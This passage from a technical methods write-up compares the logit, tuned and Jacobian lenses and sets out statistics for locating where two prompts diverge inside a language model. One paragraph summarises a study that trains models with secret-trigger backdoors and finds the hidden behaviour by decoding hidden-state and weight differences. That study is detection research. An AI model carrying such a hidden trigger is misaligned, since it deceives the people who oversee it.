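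Gurnee and colleagues also found that the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity in roughly the first third of the network. When they removed the vector $b_\ell$, the readings became almost the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens's better predictions at those layers therefore come from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. This probably explains some of the early common-word guesses that Gupta and colleagues found with the tuned lens in other models.

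### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose a different correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. Instead of training a map to predict the output, they measure how a small change to the hidden state at one layer alters the final hidden state. A Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in entry $i$ of the final vector per unit of change in entry $j$ of the earlier one. The Jacobian is different for every text and position, so they average it:

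$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \geq t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

The change occurs at position $t$, and $t'$ runs over $t$ and all later positions, because attention carries information forward through the text. The average covers a thousand passages of 128 tokens each. If a direction at layer 15 usually leads the model to write "Paris", either immediately or a few words later, the J-lens gives "Paris" a high score, even if the unembedding matrix would decode that direction as something else. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

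Fitting the lens takes more computation than one might expect from the formula. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), which uses the lens to look for hidden behaviour in models, notes that each passage needs one backward pass (the calculation that yields gradients) for every entry of the hidden state. For a model with 4,096 entries, a thousand passages need about 4 million backward passes, though software can run many at once. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests on Sonnet 4.5, ten passages were enough to beat the other two lenses. After fitting, each reading takes one matrix multiplication.

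Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a known intermediate concept, one that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They checked how highly each lens ranked that concept at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets, with a modest lead over the logit lens on two and a substantial lead on four. The tuned lens came last. They also report that intervening along the J-lens's directions changes the model's output more than intervening along the other lenses' directions.

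These results support the claim that the J-lens reveals intermediate steps better, at least in Claude models. But the tests measure what the J-lens was designed to do. On the two sets where the tuned lens recovered almost nothing, the researchers read the model at positions where the next token was a full stop or a line break. A lens trained to predict the next token would naturally output punctuation there. At a decision token, the next token is the answer, so this weakness matters less.

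Gurnee and colleagues also measured how well each lens predicts the model's actual next token, and found the reverse order. The tuned lens was the best at every depth, as expected from its training. The J-lens was the worst, and through most of the network its predictions were further from the model's final distribution than those of the uncorrected logit lens. They regard this as a feature because the J-lens isn't meant to predict the output.

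The formula makes this result less surprising. A first-order approximation of the final hidden state would need a constant term as well as the matrix, to account for what the later layers add on average. The J-lens has no such term, so it captures how the output would change if the hidden state changed, but leaves out much of what the output would be without that change.

Independent results for the J-lens are mixed. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B to show a hidden behaviour when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. One of their methods averages the difference between the hidden states of the altered and original models on ordinary text, then decodes the average into tokens. This is similar to decoding the difference between two prompts. Using the J-lens instead of the logit lens raised the rank of the word that reveals the behaviour when that behaviour was a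 fixed reply or a favourite topic, but not when it was compliance with harmful requests. When they decoded differences between the models' weights, the J-lens improved the word's median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely helped once they combined the layers into one ranking, because it also raised the same unrelated tokens at many layers.

A refinement, the J++-lens, groups similar hidden states before averaging and gives less weight to groups whose readings make little sense. It improved the weight-based method in all 12 settings, but the results were again mixed for differences in hidden states. Unlike the J-lens, it needs labelled practice tasks.

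### The failed attempt on GPT-2

An informal attempt to show the J-lens's advantage on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium failed almost completely. Its author recorded how highly each lens ranked the model's final top token at each layer on 60 prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank for that token was in the thousands at the early layers, while the logit lens's was never worse than 43. In GPT-2 Medium, the author counted one layer out of 23 as a win for the J-lens, but the ranks there were nearly equal, at 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens.

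The GPT-2 test measures next-token prediction, at which the J-lens is the worst of the three lenses in Anthropic's own data. Gurnee and colleagues' paper would therefore lead us to expect a poor result here, although the deficit is strikingly large. The test did not look for intermediate concepts such as "Mars", which are the basis of the claim that the J-lens works better.

In the same test, at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the J-lens was also worse than the logit lens at predicting each of the next five tokens, by 8 to 9 nats. This result is harder to dismiss because the J-lens averages over effects on later positions, so it might be expected to do well at predicting words further ahead. Still, a concept that a model could mention soon need not be one of the next five words.

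A lack of data probably doesn't explain the J-lens's poor result, since increasing the number of passages from 30 to 150 barely changed it. The choice of positions mattered more. The first few tokens of a text have unusual hidden states, and Anthropic's reference code leaves out the first 16 positions of each passage. In GPT-2 Small, the median rank at the early layers was about 8,300 with no positions left out, 1,900 with 16 left out and 400 with 32. The J-lens lost at every setting, but a median rank that changes twentyfold with a minor setting isn't well determined. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so the J-lens had less room to improve on it.

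The two sides disagree less than it first appears, because both find that the J-lens predicts the next token poorly. It is still unclear whether the J-lens reveals intermediate steps in small models, since Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models and say they don't know how their findings depend on model size.

### Which lens to use for two prompts

The choice of lens hardly matters in the last few layers, because all three lenses converge on the model's output. It matters most in the middle layers, where researchers are also most interested in finding the point at which two runs diverge.

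The logit lens is the natural one to start with. It needs no fitting or training text, so no extra step could introduce a difference between the prompts. Its constant errors also largely cancel out of the gap shift. Gurnee and colleagues, who have their own method, still describe it as quite useful in practice. But a flat curve in the early and middle layers means little, since the difference may be present in a form the lens can't decode.

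The tuned lens is the better choice for top-1 disagreement and for divergences over the whole vocabulary, because irrelevant tokens take up less of its distribution. The objection that it skips ahead also matters less here than for a question about intermediate steps, because at the decision token we want to know about the output. But the layer where a tuned-lens curve first rises shows only that the hidden state contains enough information to predict different answers. The model itself may not form those answers until later.

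The tuned lens must be the same for both prompts, and its training text should not resemble one prompt more than the other. A lens trained only on neutral exam questions might decode those accurately but not the versions with a user's opinion added, and the resulting error would look like disagreement. In the early layers, the lens's constant $b_\ell$ largely determines its output and pulls the two runs' readings towards the same common words, so low disagreement there is only weak evidence that the hidden states are similar.

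The case for the J-lens rests on a simple piece of algebra. The constant term that it leaves out is the same in both runs, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. To first order, the difference in the final hidden states is

$$h'_L - h_L \approx J_\ell\,(h'_\ell - h_\ell)$$

This is the quantity we care about, which suggests that the J-lens could suit a comparison of two prompts better than its poor record on single predictions implies. But the approximation is rough. It holds for small changes, and two prompts can produce large ones. It uses an average over a thousand unrelated texts, including effects on later positions that don't matter for the first token of the answer. It also ignores differences that reach the decision token from earlier positions after layer $\ell$. The final normalisation is not linear, so the constant doesn't cancel exactly.

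Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They applied the J-lens just before the name. Across 14 categories with ten candidate answers each, the lens's ranking of the candidates typically agreed well with the ranking in the model's output, and the agreement increased with depth. So the J-lens can be informative about a short list even though it predicts the full vocabulary badly. An A-or-B gap compares only two options, but letters are not concepts like "soccer", and if a J-lens is fitted on ordinary text, few of the passages will have a bare "A" as an answer.

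A sensible approach is to compute the gap shift with the logit lens and at least one other lens, and to report each curve. If the logit lens shows the runs separating at layer 20 and the J-lens shows them separating at layer 14, layer 20 is the safer figure. Separation at layer 14 is a hypothesis that the researcher can test by changing the hidden state there and seeing whether the answer changes.

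## Computing the disagreement, with a worked example

Decoding gives two sets of logits for every layer, one per prompt. Several statistics can reduce each pair to a single number, and they can place the divergence at very different layers. The invented readings below are for a 32-layer model that must answer "A" or "B".

| Layer | Option gap, base prompt | Option gap, changed prompt | Top token, base prompt | Top token, changed prompt |
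|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | "the" | "and" |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.4 | "A" | "A" |
| 24 | 1.8 | 0.6 | "A" | "A" |
| 32 | 2.4 | −0.4 | "A" | "B" |

A positive gap means that "A" is ahead, so the model answers "A" to the base prompt and "B" to the changed one.

### Comparing top tokens

The simplest statistic is top-1 disagreement. Write $z_{\ell,i}$ for the logit of token $i$ at layer $\ell$ under the base prompt and $z'_{\ell,i}$ for the same logit under the changed prompt. Then

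$$D_\ell = \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_i z_{\ell,i} \neq \arg\max_i z'_{\ell,i}\right]$$

which is 1 if the highest-scoring tokens differ and 0 if they are the same. The average of $D_\ell$ over a dataset is the disagreement rate at that layer. The first divergence layer, a statistic that Han and colleagues use, is the lowest $\ell$ at which $D_\ell = 1$.

In the example, the first divergence layer is 8, because "the" and "and" are different tokens. Neither word is related to the question, and the difference in probability may be tiny. Suppose "the" has a probability of 0.30 and "and" 0.29 under the base prompt, and the two values are swapped under the changed prompt. This shift of one percentage point counts as much as the flip at layer 32.

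Restricting $i$ to the two labels removes the filler words. The top option then differs between the prompts when one gap is positive and the other negative, which first happens at layer 32. But this version misses the change at layer 24, where the gap is two-thirds smaller under the changed prompt but still positive.

The first divergence layer also tends to be too early, because a single accidental difference is enough to set it. If two runs had a 5% chance of differing by accident at each layer, independently, the chance of at least one accident in the first 16 layers would be $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or 56%. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, but a noisy model will still seem to diverge earlier than a stable one.

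*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) uses a stricter rule for a single run. It defines settling depth as the earliest layer from which the decoded top token stays the same through the last layer. The equivalent for two runs is the earliest layer from which their top tokens differ at every remaining layer, which is layer 32 in the example. This statistic is undefined when the final answers agree. The choice between first and lasting occurrence may not always matter much. When Gupta and colleagues recorded the layer where a model's eventual answer reached a given rank, they found similar patterns whether they used the first time it did so or the last.

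Another option is to start counting only at the transition layer, which Gupta and colleagues define as the earliest layer where the valid options fill all the top places in the ranking (the top four for a question with options A to D). They found this layer with the tuned lens, and it matched the results of a separate experiment without a lens, in which they copied the hidden state from a sentiment task into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the state before the transition layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it after.

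### Comparing probabilities

Divergences use the probabilities instead of just the top token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the base distribution $p$ and the changed distribution $p'$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{p'_i}$$

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, $m = (p + p')/2$:

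$$\text{JSD}(p, p') = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p' \,\|\, m)$$

The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences:

$$L_1 = \sum_i |p_i - p'_i|$$

All three can be computed over the whole vocabulary or over the options alone. With two options, the probability of "A" is $1/(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the option gap. At layer 32 of the example, that probability is 0.917 under the base prompt and 0.401 under the changed one. The L1 distance is |0.917 − 0.401| + |0.083 − 0.599| = 1.03, and the KL divergence is 0.917 ln(0.917/0.401) + 0.083 ln(0.083/0.599) = 0.593. All divergences in this table are computed this way, over the two options only.

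| Statistic | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "A", base | 0.574 | 0.622 | 0.858 | 0.917 |
| Probability of "A", changed | 0.550 | 0.599 | 0.646 | 0.401 |
| L1 distance | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.425 | 1.031 |
| KL divergence, base to changed | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.593 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Gap shift | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.2 | −2.8 |
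| Top option | same | same | same | different |
| Top token in the vocabulary | different | same | same | different |

Swapping the two prompts changes the KL divergence at layer 32 from 0.593 to 0.850, so anyone reporting it has to state the direction. The divergence also has no upper limit, and is infinite if a token has nonzero probability in the first run and zero in the second.

Storing only the most probable tokens can cause a milder version of this problem. To save space, *Dancing Tokens* keeps the top 256 tokens at each layer and gives any missing token a probability of one in a billion before computing the KL divergence. Suppose a token's probability is 0.0001 in one run and 0.00005 in the other, where it just misses the top 256. Its true contribution to the divergence is 0.0001 × ln 2, or about 0.00007. The substitute value raises this to about 0.0012, which is about 17 times too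 large, and such errors can add up over many tokens. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is safer because it never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693.

Hwang and colleagues used the L1 distance to compare final answers. They sampled each prompt several times, took the proportions of "A" and "B" answers, and counted a distance of 0.3 or more as a high shift. By that standard, layer 24 of the example already has a high shift, though the top option hasn't changed.

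The L1 distance depends heavily on how strongly the model already favored one answer. A gap shift of 1 gives a distance of 0.46 if the gap rises from 0 to 1, but only 0.02 if it rises from 4 to 5, because "A" already had 98% of the probability. The L1 distance is arguably more relevant than the gap shift for predicting whether the answer will flip. It is less suited to finding where the changed wording has an effect, because it would hide much of that effect when the model already strongly favors one answer.

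### Why whole-vocabulary divergences can lag

A whole-vocabulary KL divergence mixes the choice between the options with everything else. Let $w$ be the total probability of the option labels under the base prompt, and $w'$ their total under the changed prompt. The divergence then splits exactly into three parts:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') = D_{\text{split}} + w\,D_{\text{options}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{rest}}$$

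$D_{\text{split}}$ is the divergence between $(w, 1-w)$ and $(w', 1-w')$, so it measures any change in the labels' total probability. $D_{\text{options}}$ is the divergence over the labels alone, and $D_{\text{rest}}$ is the divergence over all other tokens.

Suppose the two labels share 1% of the probability at layer 8 in both runs and, outside the labels, the runs differ only in that "the" and "and" swap probabilities. The filler words then contribute 0.00034 nats and the labels about 0.00001, so almost all of the divergence comes from two irrelevant words. If the labels had 99% of the probability, as they might at the last layer, the divergence would nearly equal the options-only figure.

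This split suggests another explanation for a delay that Wang and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. The option scores turn at about layer 19, but the KL divergence peaks later, at about layer 23 in one passage of their paper and at layer 32 in another. They infer two stages, in which the preference shifts first and a deeper change in the model's representations follows. However, the same delay would appear without a second stage if the labels' total probability $w$ rises after layer 19, because the KL divergence multiplies the disagreement about the options by $w$. Computing the divergence over the four options alone would help to separate the two explanations.

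Their measure of preference, the Decision Score, has a different limitation. For option $x$ with logit $l_x$, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}$$

where $l_{\min}$ and $l_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest logits among the options. The best option always scores 1 and the worst always scores 0, so logits of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 give the same scores as 2, 12, 22 and 32. An early layer with almost no preference can therefore appear decided about a single question, although averaging over many questions evens this out. With only two options, the score has no information beyond which one is ahead.

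### The gap shift

The gap shift keeps the size of the preference and leaves out the filler words. With $g_\ell$ for the base gap and $g'_\ell$ for the changed gap,

$$\Delta_\ell = g'_\ell - g_\ell$$

In the example, the gap shift is −0.1 at layers 8 and 16, −1.2 at layer 24, and −2.8 at layer 32. A shift of 0.1 is about as large as the rounding error that Chlenski and colleagues measured in a small Qwen model, so layer 24 is the first with a clear effect. The two prompts therefore diverge at layer 8 by whole-vocabulary top-1, at layer 24 by the gap shift, and at layer 32 by options-only top-1. Layer 24 is the best of these three estimates of where the new wording begins to affect the choice between "A" and "B".

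The layer still depends on a threshold. If the rule is "the first layer with at least a quarter of the final shift", the threshold is 0.7 and the answer is layer 24. Requiring half of the final shift raises the threshold to 1.4 and moves the answer to layer 32. The researcher should pick the rule before looking at the curves, or report the layer under several rules.

A change of wording that makes models abandon their first choice would raise the A-minus-B gap on some questions and lower it on others, so the average shift over a dataset could be near zero. Hwang and colleagues avoid this by taking the logit of the option the model chose under the base prompt and subtracting the logit of the alternative. A negative shift then always means movement away from the original choice.

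This reordering biases the average gap shift. Suppose a model has no real preference on any question, and each wording independently pushes the gap to +1 or −1 with equal probability. After the reordering, the base gap is always +1, because the model's own choice sets the sign. The changed gap is still +1 or −1 equally often, so it averages 0. The average gap shift is therefore −1, although the new wording had no systematic effect. This is regression to the mean. A paraphrase control, reordered in the same way, has the same bias and shows how large it is. In studies of social pressure, researchers can avoid the bias by basing the sign on something else, such as the answer the user suggested.

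### What the gap shift cannot detect

Write $n$ and $n'$ for the hidden states in the two runs after the final normalisation. Each option gap is the dot product of this state with $u_A - u_B$, the difference between the unembedding matrix's columns for "A" and "B", so the gap shift is

$$\Delta = (n' - n)\cdot(u_A - u_B) = \|n' - n\|\,\|u_A - u_B\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the difference in the states and the direction $u_A - u_B$. If the angle is 90 degrees, the gap shift is zero, however much the states differ.

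For example, suppose $u_A - u_B$ is (1, −1, 0) and the two normalised states are (1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, −1). The option gap is 2 in both runs, so the gap shift is zero, even though the third entry has the opposite sign in the second run. That entry could encode, for example, whether the user seems upset or whether the question looks like a test.

In a real model whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, the gap shift measures one direction and ignores the 4,095 others at right angles to it. The cosine between that direction and a randomly chosen one is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64, so a random difference between two hidden states would have only about 1.6% of its length along the option direction. We should therefore expect a small gap shift even when a change of wording has a large effect unrelated to "A" versus "B". A question with four options adds only two more directions to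 measure.

Whole-vocabulary divergences cover nearly every direction, since there are many more tokens than entries in the hidden state. But they give each token a weight that depends on its probability. If $\delta_i$ is the change in token $i$'s logit, then for small changes

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_{i \sim p}(\delta_i)$$

which is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. A difference that affects only improbable tokens hardly counts.

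Comparing the hidden states directly avoids this weighting. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared both kinds of measure on words with two meanings, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about a deposit. They measured the cosine distance between hidden states (1 minus the cosine of the angle between them) and the KL divergence between the decoded predictions. In GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, the hidden states were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together, while the KL divergence was largest in the final layers.

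Two features of the study make the late peak in KL less impressive. Scott and colleagues kept only word pairs whose final predictions differed by more than 0.5 nats, which guarantees a substantial divergence at the end. In the two larger models, the KL divergence was also no longer finite in the last layers. They attribute this to nearly certain predictions, which is odd because many words could follow a word like "bank". Their description of the method includes the unembedding matrix but not the final normalisation, and omitting that step could make late-layer distributions much too sharp. The finding about hidden states doesn't depend on this.

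The total size of the difference between the hidden states can also predict behaviour. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave five models matched conversations with and without hints of the user's race, gender or age, then asked for film recommendations. They subtracted the two hidden states at the last input token and divided the length of the result by the length of the hidden state for the bare request. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models. In those two conditions, the correlation between this ratio and the size of the change ranged from 0.39 to 0.85, depending on the model and the measure of change. For hints that the user was white, which did not significantly change any model's recommendations, the correlation with the change in content was at most 0.34. Because the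 ratio doesn't show what the difference means, it complements the gap shift but can't replace it.

### How much disagreement to expect by chance

A dataset's disagreement rate also needs a baseline. Suppose a layer's top option is "A" with probability $p$, independently of the prompt. The two runs disagree if the first gives "A" and the second "B", which has probability $p(1-p)$, or if the first gives "B" and the second "A", which has the same probability. The chance level is the sum:

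$$D_{\text{chance}} = 2p(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is 0.5, and at $p = 0.95$ it is 0.095. A layer that carries no information about the questions but decodes to "A" 95% of the time would show 9.5% disagreement, which is easy to mistake for evidence that both prompts lead to the same answer based on the question.

Such biases are common in the middle layers. Gupta and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B leaned towards "A" in these layers on multiple-choice questions. On a sentiment task, it favoured "positive" on average until the last layer. The smaller GPT2-XL had extreme biases. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens, so the logit lens's own bias doesn't explain these results.

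The lean towards "A" probably arises because so many English sentences begin with that word, as *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) proposed. When the researchers offered both "A" and "I" as labels, small models switched to favouring "I", which fits this explanation. The study looked at final answers from models that are now old, but the same word frequencies could affect a middle layer of a newer model.

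The correction is to divide the observed disagreement by the chance level. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a version of Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

$\kappa$ is 0 when the runs agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Suppose the runs disagree on 8% of questions at layer 8, where $p$ is 0.95, and on 30% at layer 32, the last layer, where $p$ is 0.5. Then $\kappa$ is 0.16 at layer 8 and 0.40 at layer 32, so the runs agree more, relative to chance, at the last layer. The raw curve rises steeply between these layers, which on its own would suggest that the two prompts lead to the same answers early on and different ones later.

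If the changed prompt alters the bias, so that "A" comes first with probability $p'$ instead of $p$, the chance level becomes $p(1-p') + p'(1-p)$. With more than two options and the same bias in both runs, the chance level is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, or 0.75 for four equally likely letters.

Shuffling gives the chance level without a formula. The researcher compares the base run of one question with the changed run of another, over many random pairings, and computes the disagreement as before. This works for any statistic, including whole-vocabulary top-1 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a logit-lens study of how models represent tasks, used 1,000 such shuffles to test whether two of its measures disagreed more often than they would by chance.

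The gap shift needs no such correction, since a constant bias cancels out of it.

### Intervals for a dataset

Each question gives one gap shift per layer, and the natural summary is the average over questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to compute the uncertainty when two models answer the same questions, and the method carries over directly to one model with two prompts. The standard error comes from the differences $\Delta_i$ for the $n$ individual questions:

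$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\Delta_i - \bar{\Delta})^2}$$

Suppose the average shift over 200 questions is −0.5 and the shifts have a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is 0.14, and the 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from −0.78 to −0.22. If the researcher ignores the pairing and treats the two sets of gaps as unrelated samples, each with a standard deviation of 3, the standard error rises to 0.30. The interval then runs from −1.09 to 0.09, which includes zero, so the same shift is no longer distinguishable from zero. Pairing helps because a question with a large gap under one prompt usually has a large gap under the other.

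Another advantage of reading logits over sampling answers is that the reading for a given prompt is fixed, so the only remaining uncertainty comes from which questions are in the dataset. Miller makes the same point about probabilities in general.

The formula assumes independent questions. Asking 200 questions in two option orders each doesn't give 400 independent observations. Paraphrases of one question, or several questions about one text, aren't independent either. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages.

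Miller considers the formula sufficient for a plain average. The bootstrap is useful for statistics that have no simple formula, such as the layer where an average curve first crosses a threshold. The researcher draws 200 questions at random from the 200, allowing repeats, then recomputes the whole curve and records the crossing layer. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded layers gives the interval. Each draw has to take a question with all its versions, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions. Similarly, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole clusters.

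The average curve may not describe any individual question, and a confidence interval can't show whether it does. If the shift appears suddenly at layer 16 for half the questions and at layer 24 for the other half, the average rises in two steps. If the shifts were spread over more layers, the average would look like a smooth build-up. A histogram of the crossing layer for each question would reveal the difference.

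Divergences, L1 distances and absolute gap shifts can't be negative, so their average is above zero for any two prompts that differ at all, and an interval that excludes zero isn't evidence of a real effect. The right comparison is with the paraphrase control. For each question, the researcher subtracts the divergence between the base prompt and its paraphrase from the divergence between the base prompt and the changed prompt, then applies the formula to those differences. *A Calibrated Instrument* also runs its whole procedure on a comparison with no true effect. A lens study could do this by comparing two sets of paraphrases, where the analysis should find a significant difference only about 5% of the time.

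### Testing many layers at once

A researcher who tests each of 32 layers at the usual 5% level should expect 1.6 false positives if no layer has a real effect. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 81%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. *Steerable but Not Decodable* applied it to sets of 12 tests. The correction is stricter than necessary when neighbouring layers give nearly the same result.

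The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Yan and colleagues applied within each model, is more lenient than Bonferroni. It ranks the 32 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $0.05k/32$, and accepts that layer and every layer with a smaller p-value. This aims to limit the share of false positives among the accepted layers to 5%, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of having any. Any such correction has to cover every test, which in a lens study includes any layers, token positions and lenses that the researcher tried and dropped. *evalci*, which offers Benjamini–Hochberg and Holm's refinement of Bonferroni, corrects across all the comparisons it runs, so users can't correct only for the ones they report.

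Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they compare brain recordings from two conditions at hundreds of neighbouring time points, and one of their methods suits layers well. Swapping the two prompts reverses the sign of a question's gap shift at every layer. If the prompts were interchangeable, the reversed curve would be as likely as the original. The researcher therefore reverses the whole curve for about half the questions, chosen at random, averages across questions again, and records the longest unbroken run of layers above some threshold. After 1,000 repetitions, a real run longer than 95% of the random ones counts as significant. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain* used this test on magnetic recordings of brain activity, and notes that measuring run length favours weak, extended effects over short, strong ones. An effect confined to the last two layers could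 therefore fail the test.

The test also assumes that, under the null hypothesis, a shift of any given size is equally likely to be positive or negative. This holds for the shift in the A-minus-B gap, but not when the base answer determines which direction counts as positive, because regression to the mean then pushes the shifts in one direction.

A significant run of layers doesn't establish where the effect begins. Two studies of electrical brain activity, *Temporal Dynamics of Sensitivity to Second-Order Facial Relations* and *Auditory and Semantic Processing of Speech‐in‐Noise in Autism*, caution that such tests don't give reliable estimates of timing, and the same applies to layers. If the run covers layers 22 to 32, the evidence is for a difference somewhere in that range, and the starting layer needs its own interval. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain* used the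 bootstrap to get such intervals for onset times.

A significant result at layer 24 and a non-significant one at layer 16 also don't prove that the two layers differ, because similar effects can fall on either side of the significance threshold. The direct test subtracts each question's gap shift at layer 16 from its gap shift at layer 24, then randomly reverses the signs of these differences. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compared layers of GPT-2 and Mistral this way, with 10,000 random reversals for each pair of layers.

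Averaging over a band of layers chosen in advance reduces the number of tests to one. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language-model agents that give in to a majority, does this with its own statistic. It measures how often the name of the entity behind the agent's original answer is among the 100 highest-ranked tokens, subtracts the same rate for an unrelated entity, and averages over a pre-registered band. The band excludes the last layer, where every lens reproduces the output. A band is also safer than a single layer when the lens is trained. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) trained lenses from three random starting points and found that the broad results held each time, but the exact layer the lens picked out changed.

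### Comparing models of different depth

Layer 24 is near the end of a 28-layer model and halfway through a 48-layer one. The usual solution is to convert layers to relative depth. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which traces how models read bar charts, numbers the layers of an $L$-layer model from 0 to $L-1$ and uses

$$d_\ell = \frac{\ell}{L-1}$$

so that the first layer is at 0 and the last at 1. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) divides the layer number by the total number of layers instead. The difference is small, but a paper should state which it uses.

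Converting layers to a share of depth can change a result considerably. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured how much later rare tokens settle in the logit lens than very common ones. The delay was 0.4 layers in Pythia-70m and 7.0 layers in Pythia-1.4b, more than 17 times as long. Pythia-70m has 6 layers and Pythia-1.4b has 24, so the delays are about 7% and 29% of depth, and the second is only a little over four times the first. With the tuned lens, the delays in the paper's five models were between 0.73 and 1.25 times as long as with the logit lens. A difference of a few percentage points in depth between two models is therefore too small to interpret without checking a second lens.

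*Inside VLM Chart Reading* cautions that layers at the same relative depth in different models aren't necessarily equivalent. One model may reach a given stage of a computation at 40% of its depth and another at 60%. Researchers can instead start from the transition layer that Gupta and colleagues define, where the answer options reach the top of the token ranking, and measure how much later the two prompts diverge. The first divergence layer remains a poor choice even when converted to relative depth, because a model with 64 layers has twice as many chances of an accidental difference as one with 32.

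Results from several models tested on the same questions aren't fully independent evidence, since a badly worded question can affect all of them. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) handles related questions with a mixed-effects model, a regression in which each group of questions has its own baseline. Failing to find a difference between two models' curves doesn't show that the curves are the same, because the dataset may have been too small. To support that claim, the researcher has to choose in advance the largest difference that would be negligible, such as 5% of depth, and show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that limit. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used this kind of equivalence test when comparing layer profiles across five models with 28 to 48 layers.

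## What happens when only the wording or framing changes

Two 2026 studies used the lens on prompts whose wording changes while the facts should stay the same, and their findings about depth appear to conflict. Hwang and colleagues reframed difficult decisions and found that those that flipped separated from the rest only in the last few layers. The other study changed "$5" to "5 dollars" in school mathematics problems and found that the two runs first differ much earlier, about a third of the way through the network in Mistral, and earlier still when the final answer changes. Both tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

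### Reframing a decision

The framing benchmark, FRAGILE, covers moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. It changes the wording in three ways. Value-tinted narration retells the scenario to emphasize a value such as security. A temporal slice stresses the short-term or long-term consequences of an option. Narrative vividness makes an option more concrete, so that "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

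The framing always favours the option the model didn't choose at first. If the model originally chose A, only option B gets the vivid description. The flip rates therefore measure how often framing that favours the other option changes the answer, and a framing picked at random would probably flip fewer answers. Each model answered every prompt ten times with random sampling, and the majority answer counted as its answer. The table gives the share of answers that flipped, with the rate for a paraphrase alone in brackets.

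| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Temporal slice | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Narrative vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Value-tinted narration flips about twice as many answers as a paraphrase, and vividness flips no more than a paraphrase does. The paper's abstract reports an average flip rate of 28.6% without subtracting the paraphrase rate, so it overstates the effect of framing.

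The temporal effect comes largely from medical triage, where Mistral flipped 56.0% of the time under temporal framing and 12.5% under a paraphrase. In triage, how soon something will happen is part of the medical question, so a model may reasonably treat a word like "immediately" as information about the patient. On moral dilemmas, Llama and Mistral flipped less often under temporal framing than under a paraphrase.

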